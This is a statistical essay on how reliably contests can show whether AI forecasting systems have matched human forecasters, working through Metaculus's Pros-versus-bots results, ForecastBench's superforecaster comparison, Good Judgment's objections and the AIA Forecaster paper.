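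Dominus argues that the two leading entries should still be tested without correction because other people had named them before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in July 2026 because it had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and most of the outcomes behind that ranking were probably also in the August data. Luck still accounts for part of an entry's lead when someone picks it from the top of a leaderboard, even if a different person runs the test.

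The correction also doesn't rule out that some entry is better than the market. Cassi's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.009. An entry with that much noise would need a true advantage of about 0.04 to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. The market's average Brier score was only 0.077, so the entry's score would have to be less than half the market's. Even the uncorrected intervals may be too narrow, because the resampling treats questions as independent. The superforecasters' result, for example, comes from 57 questions that they answered on a single day in July 2024.

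According to Dominus's analysis, an entrant who submitted the market price that ForecastBench supplied would have done at least as well as 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard. The analysis was posted on a forum with a link to its code but without peer review, and its exact counts need independent confirmation.

Developers who enter many versions of a bot create the same problem on a smaller scale. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots. If all 62 were equally good and their luck was independent, the expected top score would be about 2.3 standard errors above their average. A company that enters ten versions and advertises only the top scorer would gain about 1.5 standard errors from luck alone.

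### Choosing the best humans by past scores

The humans in these contests usually come from the top of earlier leaderboards, which they reached partly by luck. Their skill carries over to the next contest but their luck doesn't, so on average they finish closer to the middle of the field. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions and pick the top 2%. How much of that group's lead comes from skill depends on how much forecasters differ in skill. Suppose their true average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the luck in each forecaster's score is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. After 100 questions, skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in average scores. The top 2% lead the average by 0.034, but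 half of that is luck, so their expected lead next season is 0.017. Only about one in six of them will be in the top 2% again.

With 400 questions, luck accounts for only a fifth of the lead held by the top 2% of forecasters. Their expected lead in the next season is 0.022, and about four in ten of them stay in the top 2%.

The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters did better than this kind of calculation might suggest. Mellers and colleagues (2015), quoted by Aldous, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions and, two years in a row, did not regress to the mean as expected. According to Hindustan Times, the same research found that they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Aldous thinks the assumption behind their selection, that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability,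 still deserves scrutiny. The project also put its top performers into elite teams, which may have made them better, so their later results don't show how much of their accuracy came from picking the right individuals.

Repeated high finishes are better evidence of skill than a single win because they are much harder to explain by luck. *Open Thread 419* (2026), on the Astral Codex Ten blog, reports that Peter Wildeford won the blog's 2025 forecasting contest against 2,974 other participants, and that he regularly finishes in about the top 20. If everyone in a field that size were equally good, an entrant would have a 0.7% chance of finishing in the top 20 in a given year, and about a one in three million chance of doing so three years running.

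A comparison between humans and bots can favour the bots if organisers choose the humans by their earlier results but the bots by their results in the current contest, because only the bots are then chosen partly for their luck in that contest. The Pros in Metaculus's contests qualify through earlier records, but their opponents in spring 2026 were the ten bots that finished highest on that season's leaderboard. If the leaderboard included the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, the same luck could have put a bot on the team and then raised the team's score against the Pros. Selecting the bots by their results in the previous season, or only on questions that the Pros didn't answer, would remove that advantage. It would also lower the bots' measured accuracy somewhat, since the ten best bots of one season are unlikely to be exactly the ten best of the next.

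## Ways to learn more from the same number of questions

In the formula n = 7.85 × variance/gap², the number of questions needed falls if the gap grows or the score difference becomes less noisy. Organisers can try to do either by changing which questions they ask or how they score them. They can also have software write more questions. Each method depends on an extra assumption, and if that assumption fails, some methods produce wrong answers that look reliable.

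### Choosing questions on which the forecasters disagree

Questions on which the machine and the human give the same probability add no evidence about which is the better forecaster. Adding a hundred of them moves the average lead towards zero and shrinks its standard error in nearly the same proportion, so the conclusion doesn't change.

Real lists contain many questions that come close to this. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Two sensible forecasters will rarely differ by more than a few points on those, so nearly all of the difference between their Brier scores will come from the other half. The near-certain questions carry more weight under the log score.

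An earlier example had a machine that was typically off by 10 points and a human who was off by 12, with unrelated errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected gap on a question is about 0.18 × (p−q)², so large disagreements carry most of the evidence. These counts come from the formula:

| Questions used | Gap in Brier score | Questions scored | Questions both must forecast first |
|---|---|---|---|
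| All | 0.0044 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Half with the largest disagreement | 0.0082 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Top quarter | 0.0127 | 2,050 | 8,200 |
| Top tenth | 0.0193 | 1,350 | 13,500 |

As the last column shows, nobody knows where two forecasters disagree until both have forecast, and by then it is better to score every question. Selecting questions by actual disagreement therefore saves only the work of resolving the rest.

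To save the humans' time, organisers have to guess where they will disagree with the machine, but choosing the questions on which the machine differs most from the market biases the comparison against the machine. Suppose a machine, a team of experts and a market price are all typically off by 10 percentage points, with unrelated errors. The organisers give the experts only the quarter of the questions on which the machine and the market differ most. The machine's errors on many of those questions are unusually large, so its mean squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.0195, while the experts' stays at 0.010. The experts now appear better by 0.0095, although the two are equally good. The bias shrinks if the experts share the market's errors. A fairer method is to pick questions that divide forecasters outside the contest, such as volunteers and unrelated AI models.

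Selecting questions also changes what the contest measures. The top quarter shows who is right when the two forecasters differ a lot, and the score gap there is almost three times the gap on the whole list. An organiser who wants the gap for the whole list can draw each question with a probability proportional to the expected disagreement, then divide its score difference by that probability. If the organiser guesses the disagreements perfectly, this takes about 3,800 scored questions instead of 5,900.

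Organisers have to fix the selection rule before any outcomes are known. Suppose two equally good forecasters say 60% and 40% on 100 even-odds questions and each wins 50. If someone afterwards drops 20 of the questions one of them lost, calling them unfair or badly worded, that forecaster has a significant lead. Even if the rule looks only at the size of the disagreement, an organiser who has seen the outcomes can try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 15 points and report the most flattering one.

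### Adjusting for difficulty

The US intelligence research agency IARPA required everyone in its forecasting tournament to answer the same questions. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) reports that competing teams had to update their forecasts on every open question daily. A benchmark that runs for years can't give every AI system the same questions, because new systems keep arriving after old questions have resolved.

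Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from every forecaster's Brier score. For questions taken from prediction markets, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price.

In the earlier example, where the machine's forecast was 80%, which was correct, and the human's was 70%, separate lists took about 6,500 questions each, instead of the 502 needed when both forecast the same questions. If the market price is 85% on every question, subtracting the market's score reduces the separate lists to about 1,260 questions each, because most of the luck in a forecaster's score is also in the market's.

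This assumes the market is equally accurate on both lists. If its typical error is 8 points on one list and 5 on the other, the forecaster who got the first list looks better by 0.0039, which is nearly as large as the 0.0044 gap in the example above. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, recent AI systems would look worse than they are.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions. Vaticinus Research's preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) shows that the subtraction then shifts every forecaster's average by the same amount. The ranking by edge over the market matched the ranking by Brier score in all 25 ForecastBench rounds that the preprint examined.

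Many ForecastBench questions come from data series and have no market. For these, the benchmark estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty jointly from all the scores. Suppose an old model averages 0.15 on a July list and 0.10 on an October list, which makes October look easier by 0.05. If humans scored 0.12 in July and a new model scored 0.08 in October, the new model's score is equivalent to 0.13 on the July list, so it trails the humans by 0.01. That gap includes the noise from comparing the old model with the humans in July and with the new model in October. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.010, the gap has a standard error of 0.014, and it grows with each additional comparison needed to connect two forecasters.

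The old model also has to be as good in October as it was in July. Without access to news, its score may have worsened by 0.01 because its knowledge is out of date. October's questions would then look harder than they were, and the new model's true deficit would be 0.02. ForecastBench limits this error by leaving models out of the estimation more than a year after their training data ends.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so their relative positions depend entirely on the models in between. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the adjustment a serious attempt at the problem but objects that the comparison is extrapolated, and its *Not So Fast* adds that the comparison grows less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the second objection is sound for the data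 questions, because the chain of intermediate models does get longer. For market questions, time matters only if the markets' accuracy changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew every forecaster's true skill. Dominus reports the results from the institute's *Updated Ranking Methodology*. The rank correlation with true skill, which is 1 when the order is perfect, was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier score relative to a baseline, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. In some scenarios, the chosen questions were much harder for forecasters than for the market, or the reverse. The adjustment is clearly better than nothing when question lists differ, but a simulation can't show how far real lists depart from its assumptions.

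One such departure is an edge that varies with difficulty. Dominus finds that when the market's Brier score on a question is 1 unit higher, the average forecaster's is only 0.67 higher, and concludes that forecasters catch up with the market on hard questions. Part of this pattern could arise just because forecasters are more cautious than the market and stay closer to 50%. If the price is 10% and a forecaster says 20%, the market's score is 0.80 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, while the forecaster's is 0.60 higher. The ratio is 0.75 even if the forecaster has no skill that the market lacks.

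Dominus's other check groups questions by price, which avoids this problem because the price is known before the outcome. The average entry's edge over the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the difference was 0.013. If two equally skilled entries in that stronger group had lists with 70% and 30% uncertain questions, their adjusted scores would differ by about 0.005. Allowing for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their lead over the market only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

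### Item response models

Difficulty adjustment gives every question the same weight. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school tests, also estimate how well each question separates strong from weak candidates. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted one to the Brier score. They rounded forecasts to six values from 0% to 100%, so that only six scores were possible. In their model, the chance that a forecaster with skill s gets a Brier score of x on a question is proportional to

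exp[a(1−x)(s − b − c)],

where b is the question's difficulty, c is a constant for each possible score, and a is the question's discrimination. When a is high, the chance of a good score rises steeply with skill. The estimate of a forecaster's skill then depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, in which each question's weight is its discrimination.

They fitted the model to 241 active Good Judgment Project forecasters and 157 yes-or-no questions. The questions' discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, so the most heavily weighted question counted about 260 times as much as the least. The model separated the 91 superforecasters from the other 150 forecasters by 2.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the average Brier score. This somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because its skill scale spreads out the best forecasters, whose Brier scores are bunched together.

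Predicting later results is a harder test. For the 130 forecasters who also took part in the project's fourth year, the model's skill estimates explained 39% of the variance in fourth-year Brier scores, compared with 37% for the earlier Brier scores. If half the variance in the earlier Brier scores was luck, that improvement is about what 10% more questions would give. With only 130 forecasters, the difference could be due to chance.

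The model is more useful when many forecasts are missing. Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters on the same 157 questions. The correlation between true and estimated skill was 0.97 with complete data and still 0.88 after they deleted 80% of the forecasts at random. When weaker forecasters skipped more questions, the correlation was 0.85. They generated the data from the model itself, so the simulation shows that the method works if the model is right.

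The model fits surprising events badly. Of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed, it fitted 13 poorly, compared with 7 of the 120 on which nothing changed. The badly fitted questions had an average discrimination of only 0.3, so they received little weight. Bo and colleagues argue that nobody could have foreseen some of these events, which therefore provide little evidence of skill. But weights that depend on the outcome make the score improper. If questions get half the usual weight whenever something changes, a forecaster who believes that a change has a 10% chance gets the best expected score by saying about 5%. This rewards the overconfidence about rare events that a forecasting contest should detect. Estimating the weights from information available before the outcome would avoid this problem.

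Discrimination can't be estimated from two contestants. For a contest between one machine and one expert team, the weights would have to be estimated from a larger field, and they may not suit forecasters who are better than everyone in that field. According to Vaticinus Research, Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on prediction markets, uses an item response model to give less weight to questions that the market has already priced. Such models usually assume that questions are independent once skill is known. AI Prophet's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* gives an example of two questions for which this assumption fails badly: whether Bitcoin will pass $100,000 and whether it will pass $100,500.

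### Scoring against a later market price

All these methods keep the largest source of noise, which is that each outcome is either 0 or 1. A later market price can take its place. Write r for the price of the contract some time after both forecasts. The Brier score difference becomes

(q−r)² − (p−r)² = 2(p−q)(r−m).

This is the earlier formula with r in place of Y. The formula is linear in r, so the expected difference depends only on r's average. If that average is θ, the expected difference is unchanged, while the variance falls from 4(p−q)²θ(1−θ) to 4(p−q)² times the variance of r.

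At even odds, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. A later price with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a variance of 0.0225, so a contest scored against that price needs about one-eleventh as many questions. Detecting a human error of 10 points then takes 71 questions instead of 785. If the price has moved further, with a standard deviation of 0.30, detecting the same error takes 283 questions.

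*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves more generally that replacing the outcome with a stand-in that has the same mean doesn't change which forecast scores better on average. The comparison becomes more precise if the stand-in varies less than the outcome. This holds for every proper score for a yes-or-no event, including the log score, because the difference between two forecasts' scores is linear in the outcome.

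Dominus's figures suggest how large the saving could be on real questions. Over 3,175 ForecastBench market questions, the price on the forecast due date had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. If prices are unbiased, the difference of 0.0076 equals the average squared price movement, so prices typically moved by about 9 percentage points over the ten days. The variance of the outcomes around the earlier price is 0.0843, about 11 times the average squared movement.

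The method also gives results sooner, since a question about 2030 can contribute to a comparison next month if someone runs a market on it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses stand-ins for outcomes that nobody will observe, and traces the idea to schemes that reward honest restaurant reviews by comparing them with other people's reviews.

The assumption that r averages θ fails when the machine's forecast uses information that the market price doesn't reflect before the question resolves. Suppose the true probability is 60%, the machine forecasts 60%, and the human forecasts 50%. The market also starts at 50% and, apart from random movements, stays there until the outcome is announced. The gap measured against the price is 2 × 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.55) = −0.01, but the true gap is +0.01. With the same noise as before, 71 questions give the human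 an 80% chance of a significant win, even though the machine's forecasts equal the true probabilities. Adding questions makes this wrong result look more certain. The machine scores better than the human only if the average later price is above 55%, so the price has to move more than halfway from 50% to the machine's forecast.

A machine forecaster could also gain by predicting the market's mistakes. If prices tend to be too high on unlikely events, a forecaster that makes the same error beats one that reports the true probabilities. On a thinly traded market, a forecaster could even place bets that move the price towards its own forecast.

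Comparing later prices with outcomes eventually reveals such biases, but it takes many questions. In the example, an organiser needs about 170 questions to detect that the price has shifted the measured gap by 0.02, and about 2,700 to detect a shift of 0.005, which is enough to halve the machine's lead. The method therefore works best for comparing two forecasters who both know less than the market, and is unsuitable for evaluating a machine that is supposed to know more than everybody else.

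### Generating questions automatically

If each question provides little evidence, another solution is to ask far more of them. Software can write the questions, as it did for the list of 1,499 by Bosse and colleagues. Language models with web access wrote 14,073 draft questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for the 500 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Other models then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether software could find the answer. About 11% of the drafts remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

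Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Two had the wrong answer, and two should have been cancelled because the required data was unavailable. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 4.9% of resolutions are wrong (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). They estimate that 3.9% of questions need cancelling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. Expert forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

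A small error rate in resolving questions matters when events are unlikely. If 2% of both Yes and No answers are wrong, an event with a true probability of 2% appears to happen 3.9% of the time. A human who says 4% then scores better on average than a machine that correctly says 2%. On even-odds questions, these errors cancel out. The resolver and a contestant may also misread the same sources, which is harder to notice. Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and was also the best forecaster in the study. Nothing suggests that this decided the ranking, but a contest against humans should use an unrelated model or human checks.

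Bosse and colleagues tested their questions by checking whether models they expected to be stronger scored better. The Brier scores were 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.149 for GPT-5, 0.155 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.165 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is the order one would expect if the questions measure skill. They also tried breaking each question into three to five smaller ones before forecasting. On 500 questions, this improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132, and the score was better with the smaller questions in 94.4% of resamples. They call the improvement significant in the abstract, but it does not pass the usual two-sided test. If the true improvement is 0.009, detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,550 questions, slightly more than their whole list. Part of the gain may also come from researching the smaller questions two days later.

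Forecasters can learn to exploit patterns in the questions a generator produces. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, as did 71% of all the questions. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. Removing that bias alone would improve a Brier score by 0.006 to 0.016, and the upper end of that range is about the size of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 (0.015). A contestant who has seen earlier questions from the same generator therefore has an advantage that has little to do with understanding the world. Organisers can reduce this advantage by giving both sides the same past questions and answers.

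Once software writes and resolves the questions, human time limits how many can be used. ForecastBench draws 1,000 questions for language models every two weeks, according to its 2025 slides, but the human comparison in *ForecastBench* covered only 200. Even with AI assistance, the expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes to check the answer to each question, or about 325 hours for the full list.

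Forecasting a question takes longer than checking its answer. If ten experts each spend half an hour on each of 3,000 questions, they spend 15,000 hours in total, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Giving each question to only one of the ten cuts this to 1,500 hours, but the contest then compares the machine with individual experts rather than with the team's combined forecast.

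## What the contests between AI systems and strong human forecasters could detect

Since July 2024, Metaculus has run six contests between its Pros and a team of bots, with about a hundred shared questions in each. There were 122 in the last quarter of 2024, 93 in the second quarter of 2025 and 99 in spring 2026. That is enough to detect a large gap between the bots and the Pros, but not a gap of a point or two. The other comparisons that people cite as evidence that AI systems have caught up can't detect a gap that small either.

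### Metaculus's Pros against the bots

Wilson (2026) describes the spring 2026 contest in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Each week, Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from those about to go to the bots. The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so a bot could use news that broke after a Pro had last looked at it.

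Metaculus gave the Pros 100 of the tournament's 327 questions. It ranked the bots by their total score on the other 227 and chose the top ten for the bot team, so luck on the Pros' questions couldn't help a bot get onto the team. Metaculus has used this method since the first quarter of 2025.

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the intervals, except for summer 2026, where the interval is calculated too:

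| Contest | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 5.3 | 15 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 | 14 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 5.4 | 15 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
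| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 | 3.2 | 9 |

The summer figures come from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson's article of 1 December 2026 gives for the Pros' lead of 0.26 points. That p-value corresponds to a lead of 0.082 standard errors, so one standard error is about 3.2 points.

His comparison with spring provides a check. The bots' score rose by 0.99 points between the two contests. The p-value of 0.784 puts that change at 0.27 standard errors, so its standard error is about 3.6. Since variances add, removing the spring contest's standard error of 1.8 leaves √(3.6² − 1.8²), or about 3.1, for the summer contest, which is close to the first estimate.

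The summer result was closer to zero than the spring result but less precise, and it is compatible with a lead of six points for either side. The published p-values make the two seasons look more different than they were, because spring's 0.247 is one-sided and summer's 0.935 is two-sided. The two-sided value for spring is 0.49.

The smallest gap that the spring contest could reliably detect, 5.1 points, is large. When an event's true probability is 50%, a forecaster who is off by 16 percentage points loses that much, on average, to one who forecasts 50%. For the summer contest, the equivalent error is 20 percentage points. If the Pros' true lead in spring was the 1.25 points measured, the contest had about a 10% chance of producing a statistically significant result, and it would have needed about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance.

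These figures also assume that the questions were independent. A correlation of 0.02 between the score differences on every pair of the 99 spring questions would raise the smallest detectable gap from 5.1 points to nearly 9.

### What the series did establish

The Pros won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four contests, which leaves little doubt that they were better than the bots until the middle of 2025. Whether the bots improved or got worse during that year is much less clear. Their score fell from −11.3 to −20.0, but Metaculus points out that the true value could have been −15 throughout. The average of the four scores, weighted by precision, is −14.9, and if the true gap were constant, four contests would produce scores that vary at least as much as these did about 30% of the time.

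The bots then gained 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. This is about four standard errors, too large a change to be luck. Some of the gain could come from differences between the two lists of questions, but it would be surprising if most of it did.

The bots' forecasts also moved closer to the Pros'. The standard deviation of the score difference on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. If every question had been a yes-or-no question with θ(1−θ) at 0.15, the typical disagreement would have shrunk from roughly 50% versus 75% to roughly 50% versus 62%.

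When the two sides agree more, the contest measures the gap between them more precisely, but the gap is also smaller. For small errors, the log score formulas imply that a perfect forecaster's expected lead is half the variance of the score difference. In spring the standard deviation of that difference was 0.18 in log score units, so the variance was 0.033 and a perfect forecaster's expected lead would have been 0.016, or 1.6 Metaculus points. Even if the Pros had known the true probability on every question, this contest would have had only about a 15% chance of showing that they were better than the bots. They would have needed about 950 questions for an 80% chance.

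A larger lead is possible if both sides err in the same direction. According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models often hedge, giving 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%. Pros who hedge less and say 75% lead such a bot by about 12 points on average, while half the variance is only 3. This may partly explain why the Pros led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, when half the variance was about 9.

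In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If the two sides were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. Counting wins would therefore show a significant victory for the Pros, despite the tie-like result, but it ignores that the bots often won by larger margins. It also rewards exaggeration. About two-thirds of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a team could have won most of them just by giving lower probabilities than its opponents.

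The results also varied by type of question. In spring the bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine, but they led by 3.47 on numeric ones. A year earlier they had trailed badly on all three. Numeric questions once gave some bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. When the answer had to be a whole number, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers, while a human had to draw a smooth curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

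### Individual Pros against individual bots

Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. That drop looks much bigger than the change in the gap between the teams.

When scores are close together, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. On a scale that compares each entrant with all the others, the Pros' average scores in spring ranged from 18.6 to 25.3, and the highest-ranked bot averaged 20.5. If that bot had averaged 3 points more, about one standard error, only three Pros would have scored higher.

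The nine Pros' results were not independent either. The Pros read one another's forecasts, so when one was lucky, the others often were too. The nine results were therefore weaker evidence of the Pros' superiority than they seemed, and the drop from nine to four is weak evidence that the bots improved over the summer.

The gap between bots and Pros also depends on which bots are on the team. In summer, a team of the ten best bots trailed the Pros by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. The claim that bots are close to the Pros is therefore about a small group of the best bots.

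### ForecastBench's superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on its benchmark. The benchmark uses the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who all answered their questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems have been answering new questions since then.

By August 2026, according to Dominus, the human score was based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, which come from data series. The 521 include the same question at several horizons. The overall score is the simple average of the market score and the dataset score, so half of the human score depends on 57 outcomes, and each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question.

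The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute therefore called all four statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 standard errors. If the superforecasters were really better than the Google DeepMind system by two standard errors, there would still be an 18% chance of a result at least as close as the one the institute found. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is stronger evidence against a gap that large, because under the same assumption a result that close would happen only about 4% of the time. However, the p-values don't show how large two standard errors are.

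The market questions show how large they can be. Their adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so negative numbers are better:

| | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.0089 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.0086 |
| Difference | 0.0047 | −0.020 to 0.029 | 0.0124 |

The last row and the standard errors are calculated from Dominus's intervals. The two sides answered different questions, so their variances add. Cassi's lead is about 0.4 standard errors. The smallest detectable gap is 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' advantage over the market price. Detecting a gap of 0.0047 would take about 54 times as many questions on each side, or about 3,100 resolved market questions for the superforecasters alone.

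Scoring Cassi on more questions would not help much. Even if it were scored on an unlimited number, the superforecasters' 57 questions would leave a standard error of 0.0086 and a smallest detectable gap of 0.024. That part of the error can shrink only if humans make new forecasts or more of their old ones resolve.

Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on these questions, and the institute considered this important because such questions often require judgement about novel events. The result suggests that Cassi isn't far behind them. But the interval also allows for Cassi being worse by 0.020, which would mean that it had no advantage over the market.

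The institute reported stronger results on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. It said language models may have an advantage on these questions because they involve looking up a lot of data. A system can appear on that leaderboard once 225 of its questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits its forecasts. The institute's own analysis suggests that these early rankings are stable, but the same chance events can affect many questions from the same ten days.

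The humans' published scores can also fall over time without their forecasts getting any worse. The benchmark converts adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better, and the conversion depends on how hard the whole pool of questions was for the market to predict. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

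The institute itself listed most of the important caveats. Its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, the results could change as more questions resolve, and the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the claim eight days later. It also owns the trademark on the word "superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result of the comparison. Its arguments vary in strength, and each still has to be judged on its merits.

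The strongest is that the two sides have no questions in common. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the Forecasting Research Institute confirming this, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that each layer of statistical bridging adds uncertainty. For the market questions, the table above shows how much uncertainty remains even if the difficulty adjustment works perfectly.

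Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, while its own teams discuss questions and keep revising their forecasts. It cites Good Judgment Project research in which teams consistently beat individuals. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts provides part of the benefit of a team, but not the benefit of discussion. The claim therefore applies only to superforecasters who answer once and on their own. Discussion might improve a team's forecasts by more than the gap the contests are trying to measure.

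Another complaint is that many market questions don't require much judgement. Good Judgment's examples are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of what a forecaster needs to answer these questions. The complaint matters to anyone who wants to know how AI would handle a diplomatic crisis, but it doesn't make the measured scores wrong.

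The company's point about copying is more serious for a claim of parity. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that ForecastBench had shown it. Two forecasters who both submit the price unchanged get the same score, however different their abilities. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and Dominus quotes one who thought that the current price of 36% was about right. They and Cassi both did better than the price, at least before any correction for testing 527 entries. But forecasters of very different ability can still get similar scores when they all start from the same good forecast.

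ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 on the index with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price.

Good Judgment cites, as better evidence, a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions that started in November 2024. An AI system matched the market, while superforecasters, according to Good Judgment, have consistently beaten it. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight such decisions a year, so the test can have covered only about fourteen by July 2026, far fewer than the list of questions Good Judgment criticises. The decisions are also more closely linked than the questions on that list, because they all depend on the same few trends in inflation and employment.

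Its main example is a single meeting in September 2025, before which superforecasters held at 100% on a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by 0.0064. Under the log score, their forecast would have received an infinite penalty if the cut had not come. One correct outcome can't show whether that much confidence was justified.

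Hatch proposes a contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, with enough questions for a meaningful result. He says no leading AI company has accepted Good Judgment's invitation. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment worries that the new comparison will also become outdated if the humans again answer only once while the AI systems keep changing.

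In the meantime, having superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions would make much smaller gaps detectable. Suppose the superforecasters and an AI system typically differ by 10 percentage points and θ(1−θ) averages 0.08, roughly what the market's Brier scores suggest. With 90 shared market questions, as many as the 2024 human list had, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.017, half of what it is now. With 250, the number in each current ForecastBench round, it would be about 0.010. These figures apply only once the questions have resolved, and only 57 of the 90 had resolved two years after the first round.

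Superforecasters and Metaculus's Pros are different groups, as Hatch also stresses, and nobody knows which is better. An AI system's draw with one group doesn't show that it would draw with the other, so the two sets of results can't simply be pooled into a larger sample.

### The AIA Forecaster's two tests

*AIA Forecaster*, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, claimed parity with human superforecasters well before ForecastBench's leaderboard indicated it. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, the system's average Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The paper describes this performance as equal to that of superforecasters and as the first verifiable expert-level forecasting at scale.

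The humans and the machine answered the same questions here, which avoids Good Judgment's strongest objection. But the machine answered them after the fact, so it had to search for news as if it were still 2024. The search sometimes returned articles from after the forecast date. Bridgewater's researchers found this in 1.65% of search results.

The two scores differ by only 0.003, so even rare leaks could matter. A forecaster who finds the answer to a question and gives 0% or 100% improves their score on that question by about 0.11. Doing this on fewer than 3% of the questions would account for the whole difference. The 1.65% is a share of search results rather than questions, and most leaked articles probably don't reveal the outcome, so it can't be converted directly into an effect on the score.

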